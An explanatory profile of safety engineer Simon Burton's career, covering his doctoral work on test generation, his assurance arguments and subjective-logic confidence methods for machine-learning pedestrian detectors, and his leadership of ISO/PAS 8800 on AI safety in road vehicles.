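# Simon Burton: a career in safety engineering at Bosch, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York

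## Education, industry and an early safety argument for machine learning, 1996 to 2020

Simon Burton is a computer scientist and safety engineer. He works on safety assurance, which means showing, with evidence others can check, that a machine is safe enough to use. He holds the Chair of Systems Safety at the University of York in England, where he also studied. He previously spent about two decades in the car industry, finally as Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at the German engineering company Bosch, and then directed research on safety assurance at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (Fraunhofer IKS) in Munich. He also led the project that wrote ISO/PAS 8800, the first document on AI safety in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

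| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Degree in computer science, University of York; then software developer in telecommunications |
| 1997 | Return to York for a doctorate |
| 2001 or 2002 | Doctorate |
| Start dates unknown | Posts at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch |
| 2019 | Visiting professor at York, alongside the Bosch post |
| September 2020 | Scientific Director Safety Assurance, Fraunhofer IKS |
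| By July 2024 | Chair of Systems Safety, University of York |

Sources differ on the date of Burton's doctorate. Fraunhofer IKS gives 2001, the computer science bibliography dblp lists the thesis under 2002 on its page *Simon Burton 0001*, and a Purdue University reading list, *Foundational Papers in Software Testing*, gives March 2002. A few months between the examination and the filing of the final text would explain the difference, though none of the three sources confirms this. His industrial posts are harder to date. AcademicJobs' *Simon Burton* names DaimlerChrysler and Bosch without dates, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023) mentions only a 20-year career in the automotive industry that ended at Bosch.

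### Tests from diagrams

Burton told the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) that he became interested in systems safety in 1997, when he started a doctorate on the automated verification of safety-critical software. Verification means checking that a program does what its specification requires. The aircraft engine maker Rolls-Royce paid for the work. *FORmal methods and TESTing (FORTEST)*, Hierons's undated proposal for a research network, lists Burton as a York research associate with Rolls-Royce funding and long experience of telecommunications software.

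Burton's thesis is titled *Automated generation of high-integrity test suites from graphical specifications*. Engineers like to specify control software in diagrams, but diagrams can be ambiguous, and someone then has to write the tests by hand. Burton translated the diagrams into a formal mathematical notation, from which tools could derive the tests.

In a paper from the same years, Burton and John Clark, Andy Galloway and John McDermid of York applied the method to a real product, the control software of a thrust reverser (a set of pivoting doors that redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing). They wrote the paper for a NASA workshop, and it appears in the proceedings, Holloway's *Lfm2000* (2000). The software's specification ran to 70 pages, mostly tables and statecharts (diagrams of a system's possible states and the transitions between them). The team translated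 these into Z, a notation built on logic and set theory, partly with their own tool and partly by hand. They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish whether the specification defined exactly one outcome for every permitted combination of inputs and state.

The rules often failed to cover every case. In a simplified example from the paper, a door counts as deployed under one rule when its hydraulic ram is past a set position, its hinge is past 80 degrees and its lock is on. Under a companion rule, the door counts as not deployed when the ram or the hinge is short of those values or the lock is off. If the hinge is at exactly 80 degrees, the ram is past its set position and the lock is on, neither rule applies and the software has no defined answer.

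The tools then generated tests from the same formulas. Programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, so the tools split a condition such as x ≥ y into three cases: x equal to y, x one above y, and x larger still. Across the case study, they found 36 errors in the requirements and generated 499 tests, far more than engineers would have written by hand for a specification of that size. The checks could detect only gaps and contradictions. Burton and his co-authors noticed that engineers had begun to write specifications that would pass the checks, and said they did not yet know whether the requirements had improved or the errors had moved to places the checks did not cover.

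Burton published much less after he moved into industry. The dblp bibliography lists two papers between 2003 and 2015, then six between 2016 and 2019. In *I've always had a great affinity for research*, he told Hengl that his industrial work was a mixture of running research teams, developing safety-relevant systems, consulting and setting up new organisations. His last post at Bosch included strategy for the safety of automated driving. The method from his doctorate was of limited use there because it requires a specification. For the thrust reverser, a document set out what it should do in each situation, and a test compared the program with that document. Nobody can write an equivalent document for a camera that must detect pedestrians, because no list of rules about pixels defines what a person looks like.

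### Two standards and a gap between them

A car that brakes by itself when its camera detects a pedestrian can hit someone because a part has failed. For example, a memory fault could freeze the image, so that the software keeps analysing an empty road. ISO 26262 is the standard for this kind of danger. It deals with functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It covers both random hardware faults and systematic ones, such as a programmer's mistake.

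The car can also hit someone when nothing has failed. For example, low sun may shine into the camera lens and the software may fail to detect a pedestrian, even though the camera and computer work as built. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways. Low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that exposes a weakness in the system. How much it matters depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the maker intends an automated vehicle to operate. For example, low sun does not matter for a shuttle that runs only in an underground car park.

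In 2017 the experts drafting ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, were focused mainly on driver assistance, where a human supervises the car. ISO's preliminary edition of 2019 had the same focus. A manufacturer that wanted to use a trained pedestrian detector in a self-driving car therefore had to work with ISO 26262, which offers little guidance on machine learning, and a SOTIF document written mainly for driver assistance.

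The remaining option was to argue from first principles. An assurance argument, also called a safety case, is a structured, checkable argument, backed by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group*. The main claim is at the top, with lines leading down to the supporting sub-claims and then to the evidence. Boxes at the side record context and assumptions. This layout lets a sceptical reader point to the exact box that seems wrong.

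### The argument of 2017

In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann sketched an assurance argument for a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise things in images from labelled examples. The network detected objects in camera images as part of a self-driving car's collision avoidance. Burton and his co-authors chose a relatively easy case because they expected carmakers to start there. The network had one narrow task, stopped learning before the car went on sale, and produced output that other sensors could check. It would be much harder to argue for the safety of a network that steers the whole car or keeps learning on the road.

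Their top claim is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the detector is acceptable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what the detector can do, such as failing to detect people against low sun. A separate argument under ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and ordinary software defects.

The word "acceptable" has no meaning until someone specifies what the detector must achieve. The paper gives a template for this requirement: locate persons from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy of X2, a false negative rate of X3 (people missed) and a false positive rate of X4 (people reported who are not there). The values depend on the rest of the vehicle. A faster car needs more distance to stop, so X1 must be larger. If radar detects some of the pedestrians that the camera misses, X3 can be higher.

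The numbers also depend on assumptions, and the diagram records three of them: that objects and situations occur on the road about as often as the engineers expect; that the camera delivers adequate images, with enough resolution, for example, to make out a person at 100 metres; and that a network of the chosen type can achieve the required performance. The authors call this design by contract. The detector's performance is guaranteed only as long as the assumptions hold, and other parts of the assurance argument must show that they do.

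Below the top claim, the argument has a sub-claim for each known reason a trained detector can fall short.

The most basic sub-claim is that the training data reflect the environment. Without a written specification, the training examples serve as the specification, so they must include a child running out between parked cars, even though such scenes are rare and nobody can stage them safely with real children. The evidence is a record of the volume of data, its coverage of known critical situations (night, rain, dense traffic), and the results of a systematic search for combinations that nobody had listed. Synthetic images can fill some gaps, but if engineers also test on them, the argument must also assume that the results carry over to the road.

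After a detector is trained, clothing fashions change, new vehicles appear, and people may behave differently around self-driving cars. The safety argument therefore includes the claim that the detector is robust against such shifts. Data collected before launch cannot prove this, so some of the evidence has to come from the car in use. Software can compare the objects that the detector reports with the mix that the engineers assumed. If the detector reports far fewer pedestrians than expected, either it is missing them or the car is somewhere the detector was not trained for. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, an undated blog post for York, Burton wrote that a perfect assurance argument is impossible at design time, so monitoring in the field has to continue.

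The detector should also behave uniformly across critical classes of situation. This sub-claim addresses adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a human to notice but enough for the network to give a completely different answer with high confidence. The authors left open whether such images would occur naturally or be used by attackers, but valued them as a sign that a network can rely on the wrong features. Two techniques provide evidence for the sub-claim. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result, so an engineer can see whether the detector responded to the person or to the zebra crossing underneath. Uncertainty estimates separate noise in the observation, which more training data cannot reduce, from uncertainty in the model itself. High model uncertainty for pedestrians in low sun suggests that the training data contain too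 few of them.

The remaining two sub-claims are that the detector tolerates differences between the computers it learned on and those in the car, where other image filters and buffers prepare the picture, and that it tolerates changes to the vehicle, such as a new lens or a camera mounted higher up. After an update, the new version must still handle every situation that the old one handled safely, even if its average performance is better. Tests of the complete vehicle and plausibility checks while driving are relevant to both sub-claims. The plausibility checks test whether a pedestrian in one frame is still there in the next, and whether radar returns an echo from the same spot.

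Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann held that every sub-claim needs more than one source of evidence. The two most familiar sources for conventional safety-critical software are code review and measurements of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Neither is enough for a neural network, because its code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and those numbers determine its behaviour. A reviewer can approve every line without learning whether the detector will recognise a person in a wheelchair.

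A high test score has a different defect, which is that it can hide failures in rare situations. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images of pedestrians, 20 of them against low sun. A detector that misses only those 20 scores 99.8 percent, even though it fails in one of the situations that matter most. Test images also tend to share the gaps of the training images, since the same people usually collect both. The authors considered it unrealistic to demonstrate the required performance through test driving alone.

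The 2017 paper was, as its authors said, a plan for an argument. It contains no experiment and no values for X1 to X4, and its division by cause is only as complete as the list of known causes. The larger difficulty, which the authors identified, is that much of the evidence would require new verification techniques and proof that those techniques work.

### Whether the evidence deserves belief

Two follow-up papers took up parts of that programme. In 2018 Lydia Gauerhof, Peter Munk and Burton published *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, which introduced pedestrian recognition as a case study. In 2019 Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues used the same case study in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions*. They summarised the requirements in a list that left the values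 open: the size in pixels of the pedestrians to classify, how much of a person may be hidden, the permitted rates of misses and false alarms per frame, and the permitted error in the reported position.

Their main addition was the confidence argument, a second argument attached to the first, about whether a piece of evidence supports the claim above it. They set this out in symbols. Let M(i) be the output of the trained network for an input image i. In conventional software one would demand M(i) = S(i) for every input, where S is the specification. For pedestrians no complete S exists. The authors therefore used the contract from 2017. For every input that satisfies the assumptions A, the output should satisfy the guarantee G with a probability ρ above a required level:

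ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

A test measures something else. It applies some measure E to a sample s of images and compares the result with a target. The test supports the safety claim only if this implication holds:

E(s) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

Burton and colleagues listed the conditions needed to infer the right side, which the assurance argument needs, from the left side, which a successful test establishes. The sample must be able to reveal the faults that matter and represent the conditions in which the car will drive. The measure must correlate with real performance. The result must also extend to untested images, including those that trigger failures of unknown cause.

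Ordinary test sets did poorly by these criteria. They can miss systematic weaknesses and probably share the biases of the training data. A more mathematical technique searches exhaustively for adversarial changes around a given image, and it had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its result is sound for the region it searches, but it covers only the selected images, and its relation to performance on the road was unclear.

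An experiment illustrated the point about test sets. The team trained SqueezeNet, a small neural network, on CityPersons, a collection of street images with labelled pedestrians. They looked for feature maps (internal signals of the network) that responded to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich and compared the signals. The ten signals they reported were active in 80 to 85 percent of cases with the legs visible and in 5 to 25 percent with the legs covered. Parts of the network had thus come to depend on legs, which a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed as the cause. This dependence matters because prams and parked cars hide legs on the street.

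The authors had chosen those signals because they respond to legs, so a drop was to be expected. They reported internal activity but not how many more pedestrians the network missed, and in their sample image it still found a woman whose lower half was covered. The experiment supports the claim that a test score can conceal what a detector relies on, but it does not measure how dangerous that reliance is.

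Burton and colleagues concluded that the existing ways of evaluating such networks gave evidence of "only limited value" for an assurance argument, and that industry had not agreed on which combination of methods to use. Their scheme identified where confidence was missing, but it offered no way to calculate how much confidence a given set of tests justified. That question was still open when Burton left Bosch for Fraunhofer IKS in September 2020.

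## Fraunhofer IKS and the measurement of doubt in safety evidence

Burton told Hengl that he had moved to Fraunhofer IKS, an applied research institute, because he was motivated by helping society through bringing structure to important problems, and because the safety of autonomous systems needed several disciplines. He also thought that researchers were obliged to prove that systems based on machine learning were safe enough, as well as to improve their performance.

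Hengl introduced Burton as Division Director for Safety. The slides for Burton's talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) list him as Research Division Director, while his Fraunhofer IKS profile lists him as Scientific Director Safety Assurance from September 2020. It is less clear when he left, because Fraunhofer IKS's author page describes him as a former director without giving a date. He gave the talk in April 2023 and held the York chair by July 2024, so he left between those dates. A conference paper of April 2024 still lists him at Fraunhofer, but authors usually settle their affiliations months in advance.

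The research programme began with the detector, which should recognise situations that its training did not cover. The rest of the system should then adapt to reduce the risk. Evidence that both work would go into an assurance argument for approving the system. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), funded by the Bavarian economics ministry partly to develop the institute's themes, set out the reasoning behind this approach. Traditional safety engineering relies on predictable behaviour, a well-defined environment and a human who can take over. An automatic emergency brake with learned perception may have none of these. Rueß and Burton therefore proposed measuring uncertainty from every source and reducing it to a tolerable level, both during design and on the road. For example, if a brake assistant's estimate of another car's position is uncertain, it would use more of its sensing before acting.

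### An easy case and a chain of causes

In 2021 Burton and colleagues built a safety argument for a learned chassis control function, which was much simpler than pedestrian detection. The function used a form of learning vector quantization, which stores typical examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class of the nearest example. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) attributed the argument's success to the function's simplicity, which let the team establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty.

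The study suggests that the difficulty lies more in complexity than in learning itself. In the 2023 talk, Burton placed applications on a scale from linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, at the easy end to deep neural networks that predict what pedestrians will do at the hard end. His answer to whether machine learning would ever be safe enough was yes, but only up to some level of complexity and for some definition of "safe enough".

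*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a weakness in a model leads to harm. Suppose the training data contain few images of pedestrians against a low sun. The trained model then detects backlit pedestrians poorly, a weakness known as an insufficiency. This does no harm until the car drives towards a low sun (the triggering condition) and the model misses someone. If a later check, such as a comparison with radar, fails to correct the error, the car may not brake.

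Engineers can collect evidence at each point in this chain. They can measure how often the whole system fails, test the model for particular weaknesses, and check whether safeguards catch its errors during driving. They can also check whether design measures, such as adding low-sun images, remove the causes. Burton argued that measuring failures directly would rarely be enough on its own. The lower the permitted failure rate, the more precise the estimate has to be, and failures are not spread evenly over all possible inputs.

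The measured failure rate λ is a simple fraction:

λ = (test inputs that satisfy the assumptions but violate the guarantee) / (test inputs that satisfy the assumptions)

The system meets its acceptance criterion AC if 1 − λ > AC. This calculation gives every test input the same weight, but the failure rate on the road depends on how often each input occurs there. The detector that missed every pedestrian against low sun still scored 99.8 percent because such pedestrians made up only 0.2 percent of the test images. If they make up 2 percent of the pedestrians the car meets, its success rate on the road is 98 percent, and its failure rate is ten times the rate in the test.

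### Assurance uncertainty

Nobody knows the exact size of that gap, because nobody has a complete description of what happens on the road. Burton and Benjamin Herd, a colleague at Fraunhofer IKS, called this "assurance uncertainty", meaning a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. They traced it to the environment, observations of the environment and the technical system.

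A complex environment weakens the assumptions of a safety argument. Engineers may not agree on what counts as a pedestrian, where pedestrians can appear or how they behave. If engineers overlook a type of road user, the safety requirements will be incomplete, and so will the training and test data derived from them. One remedy in Burton's talk was to simplify the task by requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. Another was to restrict the operational design domain.

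Observations are imperfect because cameras have limited resolution and noisy signals, and because a data set is only a sample. People also make mistakes when they label images, and all these problems weaken the evidence.

An opaque model makes it hard to tell whether the safety argument has addressed every cause of failure. Engineers can see that a network missed a pedestrian without knowing which of several interrelated causes was responsible. The network's confidence scores do not resolve this uncertainty either, because a score of 80 percent need not mean that the network is right in 80 percent of such cases.

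Burton and Herd then asked how far numbers could describe these doubts, using a hierarchy from the work of Sheila Dow. The first level of uncertainty is random variation. The second is doubt about a measured probability, which a confidence interval can express. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and at the fourth, people do not know enough about the structure of the problem to make reliable quantitative statements. Testing more images narrows a confidence interval, but it does not show that the images resemble the road or that the engineers chose the right property to test. Burton and Herd concluded that a robust argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as quantitative evidence.

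### Opinions in place of percentages

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, tried to extend the range of doubts that a calculation can include. They used subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with uncertain beliefs. Its basic unit is an opinion about a statement such as "the detector finds the pedestrian". An opinion consists of four numbers between 0 and 1: belief b that the statement is true, disbelief d, uncertainty u, and a base rate a, which is the probability one would assume without evidence. The first three always satisfy

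b + d + u = 1

To form an opinion from r successes and s failures, Herd and Burton used the formulas

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

where W is a fixed weight, normally 2. With no tests at all, u is 1, and it shrinks as results accumulate. The expected success rate is b + a·u, so with the usual base rate of 0.5, half of the uncertainty counts as success. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. A 95 percent interval can be read from this curve.

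Doubts about the evidence enter through an operation called trust discounting. Let (b₁, d₁, u₁) be the opinion that the test supports, and (b₂, d₂, u₂) an opinion about whether the test deserves trust. The discounted opinion is

b = b₂·b₁, d = b₂·d₁, u = d₂ + u₂ + b₂·u₁

If trust in the test is complete, b₂ is 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise some of the belief and disbelief turns into uncertainty, so distrust of the test does not count as evidence that the detector is bad.

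In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) examined how confidently engineers can say that a requirement has been met. An example with constructed numbers shows how doubts about the evidence can change the answer. Suppose a detector's recall, the share of pedestrians present that it finds, must be at least 98 percent. In a test it finds 39,800 out of 40,000, a recall of 99.5 percent. If sampling error is the only doubt, the 95 percent interval runs from about 99.4 to 99.6 percent, and the detector passes comfortably.

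The engineers then check 1,000 of the labels and find that 3 are wrong. By the same formulas, 997 successes and 3 failures give an opinion about the labels of (0.9950, 0.0030, 0.0020). The data supplier also states that the images are 99 percent representative of the intended driving conditions, but nobody has verified this. The engineers accept the figure as a belief of 0.99 and treat the remaining 0.01 as uncertainty. Discounting the test result by each opinion in turn gives:

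| Doubts included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.9949 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4–99.6% |
| Also label errors | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Also representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3–99.9% |

The expected recall is still above the target, but the lower bound is now well below it. These figures imply a probability of about 18 percent that the real recall is under 98 percent. A manufacturer that needs 95 percent confidence could not claim to have met the requirement.

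The discounts have such a large effect because they reduce the weight of the whole test. The final opinion is as uncertain as one based on about 131 fully trusted test images. Adding images would hardly help, because as long as belief in representativeness is 0.99, uncertainty cannot fall below 0.01, which corresponds to 198 trusted images. The engineers would do better to investigate the supplier's figure.

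Herd and Burton demonstrated the method on real photographs. They trained a neural network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark and measured its recall for construction-site signs, which should prompt an automated highway driving function to hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 such signs, or 98 percent. Allowing for sampling error alone, they put the lower bound at 95.6 percent. They then discounted the result for calibration, the match between a network's confidence scores and how often it is right, which lowered the bound to 94 percent. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the two bounds as about 96 and 95 percent.

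They tried a range of assumed values for how well the images covered the driving conditions, which they had not measured. Coverage had the greatest influence on the lower bound, which was 91 percent with 99 percent coverage and 70 percent with 90 percent coverage.

### The judgements inside the calculation

An obvious objection to the method is that the discounts are themselves judgements. Burton and Herd had conceded in 2023 that quantitative approaches to confidence need reliable input values and are therefore subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement.

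In the constructed example, the verdict depends on the supplier's figure. If the engineers lower their belief in it from 0.99 to 0.95, the expected recall falls to 96.8 percent, below the target. The base rate also affects the expected recall. Someone who thinks a well-developed detector should start with a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5 would calculate 99.36 percent instead of 98.76 percent from the same final opinion, so the second decimal place means very little.

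Even the label check, which is based on a count, needs interpretation. An error rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean about 120 wrong labels among the 40,000. If all of them concealed missed pedestrians, there would be 320 misses instead of 200, and recall would be 99.2 percent. The discounted interval extends down to 98.2 percent. Part of the difference reflects doubt about the error rate, since 1,000 labels are a small sample, but part comes from the discounting rule, which measures trust in the test without modeling how wrong labels affect the count. Herd and Burton acknowledged that further empirical work was needed to determine how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

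The method has the advantage of stating judgements that an ordinary test report leaves implicit. A manufacturer that reports only a figure of 99.5 percent has in effect assumed perfect labels and perfectly representative data. Explicit discounts let an assessor replace the supplier's 0.99 with another value and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is useful even if nobody knows the correct value. Later work still leaves the choice of value to the analyst. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a traffic-cone detector that has a recall of 95.66 percent and adds uncertainty by hand because the quality of the data set is unknown.

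### The critique from NASA

Graydon and Holloway (2016), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, had raised a broader challenge several years earlier. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve proposals for calculating how much confidence a safety argument justifies. A paper with the same title followed in 2017. They tried to reproduce each proposal's example and then altered it to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. They succeeded with nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no replicable worked example, and the third's example was unsuited to the test.

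Many of the counterexamples involved masking. For example, an argument might claim that a manufacturer has dealt with every hazard on a list. If a technique combines confidence across the list, strong evidence about most hazards can hide missing or unfavourable evidence about one. An engineer who found such a gap would investigate it, whatever the overall score. In other cases the result depended on how the analyst had divided up the hazards, a partly arbitrary choice.

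One of the nine techniques, by Duan and colleagues, used Jøsang's opinions and the beta distribution, as Herd and Burton later did. The counterexamples do not necessarily apply to Herd and Burton's method, because Duan and colleagues calculated confidence in the claims of an argument, whereas Herd and Burton adjusted a single metric. Herd and Burton multiply their discounts, so strong evidence on one point cannot compensate for weak evidence on another. For example, if belief in the labels is 0.5, belief in the recall cannot exceed 0.5.

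Masking can still occur in two other ways. First, a doubt that nobody lists does not reduce the result, so an analyst who never thinks of checking the labels gets a higher figure than one who checks them and finds three errors. Second, the opinion, like any test score, does not show whether failures are concentrated in one group. It is the same whether the 200 missed pedestrians in the constructed example are scattered at random or are all wheelchair users. Separate opinions for each group of road users would reveal the problem, provided that someone had thought of the group and collected enough images of it.

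The critique applies more directly to a paper that Burton published after his return to York. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, extended subjective logic from one metric to the top claim of an argument. They combined an opinion on whether the assumptions hold with opinions on whether the system is safe if they do and if they do not. In ordinary probabilities, the rule is

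P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

Suppose the assumptions hold 99 percent of the time and the system is then safe in 98 percent of cases, but it has no protection when they fail. The overall figure is still 97 percent, and a reader who saw only that figure would miss the lack of protection. Graydon and Holloway described this kind of masking. Herd and colleagues partly address it by attaching an opinion to each element of the GSN diagram, so anyone who looks below the top claim can see the weak point. In the 2023 talk, Burton had also said that engineers must compensate for the remaining gap between estimated and actual risk through conservative methods or safeguards elsewhere in the system. On that view, the calculated figure is one input to a decision and cannot replace the assessor.

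Graydon and Holloway also objected that proponents usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of testing whether their technique was reliable. The objection applies to single metrics as much as to whole arguments, and the traffic-sign study is such an example. But opinions about a single metric should be easier to validate, because a manufacturer can eventually measure a detector's recall on the road, while nobody can directly observe how much confidence an argument deserved. Researchers could calculate discounted intervals for many detectors before launch and count how often the later measurements fell inside them.

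## Leading the first ISO document on AI safety in road vehicles

While Burton was studying how to measure doubt in safety evidence, he also led a group that had to agree on what evidence carmakers should collect. In July 2024 he told the University of York that he was convenor, or chair, of the ISO working group on safety and AI for road vehicles. He said he was also project lead for the group's first document, ISO/PAS 8800, a role that involves seeing the document through to publication.

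ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Burton's group, Working Group 14, belongs to the subcommittee for electrical and electronic components, which is part of the technical committee for road vehicles. A convenor runs the meetings and judges whether the experts agree enough to send a draft forward, but only the national bodies can approve it, by voting. They voted on ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), between 21 August and 16 October 2024. The text is therefore negotiated, and Burton's role as convenor does not by itself show which parts are his.

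*Road vehicles*, from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the project to 10 September 2021, a year after Burton joined Fraunhofer IKS. Two weeks later ISO presented the project to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles (ISO, 2021). Carmakers already had some guidance on machine learning, but it was scattered. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex of ISO 21448 and an annex of a planned document on automated driving alongside the draft of ISO/PAS 8800. One aim of ISO/PAS 8800 was to make such annexes consistent. Experts from industry and universities in 17 countries took part, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. ISO published the document on 13 December 2024.

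ISO publishes a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when an industry needs guidance sooner than a full International Standard could provide it. The responsible committee can approve a PAS, whereas a full standard normally also goes to a vote of ISO's wider membership. A PAS must become a standard within six years or ISO withdraws it, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022). The deadline for ISO/PAS 8800 is December 2030. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, in 2019, and became a full standard in 2022.

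### What a manufacturer has to show

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, apart from mopeds. It excludes systems unique to special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities. It covers the effect on the car of a roadside camera that reports pedestrians to it, but not the development of the camera itself.

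The document adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, which concerns functions that need awareness of their surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance.

Parts of a single system can fall under different standards. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explained in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while an ordinary program that prepares its input stays under ISO 26262.

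ISO decided against detailed requirements for products or processes because the applications vary too widely and the technology is changing too fast. Manufacturers must instead derive requirements for each project and write an assurance argument that the system meets them. ISO also proposes a causal model of how weaknesses in an AI system arise. Burton had ended the 2022 paper on his own causal model by proposing that ISO/PAS 8800 refer to such a model. This is the clearest visible link between his research and the document, although he had adapted the idea from older work on dependable computing.

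*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example that Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, wrote for the British standards body BSI. The AI system in the example detects stop signs. Each requirement on the system must trace back to a safety requirement on the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. The main requirement is that the detector find stop signs on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Two others limit false detections and the error in a sign's position.

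Hawkins translated these into two properties the network must show. The first is performance, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the box drawn around each sign. The second is robustness, meaning the network keeps that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.

If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector can meet the 95 percent requirement by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never finding the twentieth. The car may then drive past one stop sign in twenty. As a remedy, Burton's 2022 paper mentions limiting the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate.

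Manufacturers must also define a life cycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance, and search them for gaps that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Hawkins required data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example car would drive in the United Kingdom, but its roughly 52,000 images came from German roads, so the engineers had to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. Too few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic examples. People outside the development team assembled the final test set, which included difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. A balanced dataset for a pedestrian detector would include enough wheelchair users for it to learn from, even though they are a small share of the people on a street.

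These records become the evidence in the assurance argument. Hawkins drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, adding a fragment after each stage of the detector's development. A manufacturer that leaves the argument until development is finished may find that nobody kept the evidence it needs.

### One turn of the cycle

The development process in ISO/PAS 8800 is iterative. Skoglund and colleagues explain that when a test reveals an error, engineers evaluate the risk, look for the root cause and choose measures to prevent, detect or control the error. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pedestrian detector and its safeguards together may miss at most 2 percent of pedestrians in any lighting condition. In the first test, the detector misses 40 of 200 pedestrians against low sun, or 20 percent, and the safeguards catch none of these errors.

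The engineers first establish how critical the error is. A single missed frame may do no harm, because the tracking software still has the person's position from the frame before. Ten missed frames in a row are more serious, because at 20 frames per second they last half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. The recordings contain several such runs, so the engineers treat the error as critical.

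They then look for the cause. The training data may include too few backlit people, the labels may be wrong, the network's design may be unsuitable, or the requirements may have left out low sun. The engineers count the training images, check a sample of labels and look at the pictures. If glare has erased the pedestrians, more training will not help and the car needs a different sensor. In this case the people are visible and correctly labelled, but hardly any training images show low sun, so the data is the likely cause, although only retraining can confirm it.

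The engineers choose two measures. They add several thousand low-sun images to the training data, to prevent the error, and they compare the detector's output with radar, to catch the misses that remain. Burton's 2022 analysis of a pedestrian detector pairs the same two measures with this kind of weakness. It measures the success of the radar check by its diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that it catches. The rate that matters for safety is then

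remaining miss rate = detector's miss rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

The next iteration tests both measures on 2,000 new low-sun images, because the team adjusted the detector to do well on the old ones. The retrained detector misses 100 pedestrians, or 5 percent, and the radar check catches 70 of them. The remaining miss rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.70), or 1.5 percent, which is below the limit. But this figure is based on only 30 misses, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.1 percent, so a manufacturer that wants 95 percent confidence has not quite met the requirement. The engineers also repeat the earlier tests, in case the improvement in low sun has made the detector worse at night.

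They could now collect more test images or improve the radar check. If neither is enough, they must report the shortfall to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can restrict the operational design domain so that the car does not drive itself towards a low sun. Hawkins expected a real project to go through many such rounds and renegotiate requirements. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument.

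### Limits and objections

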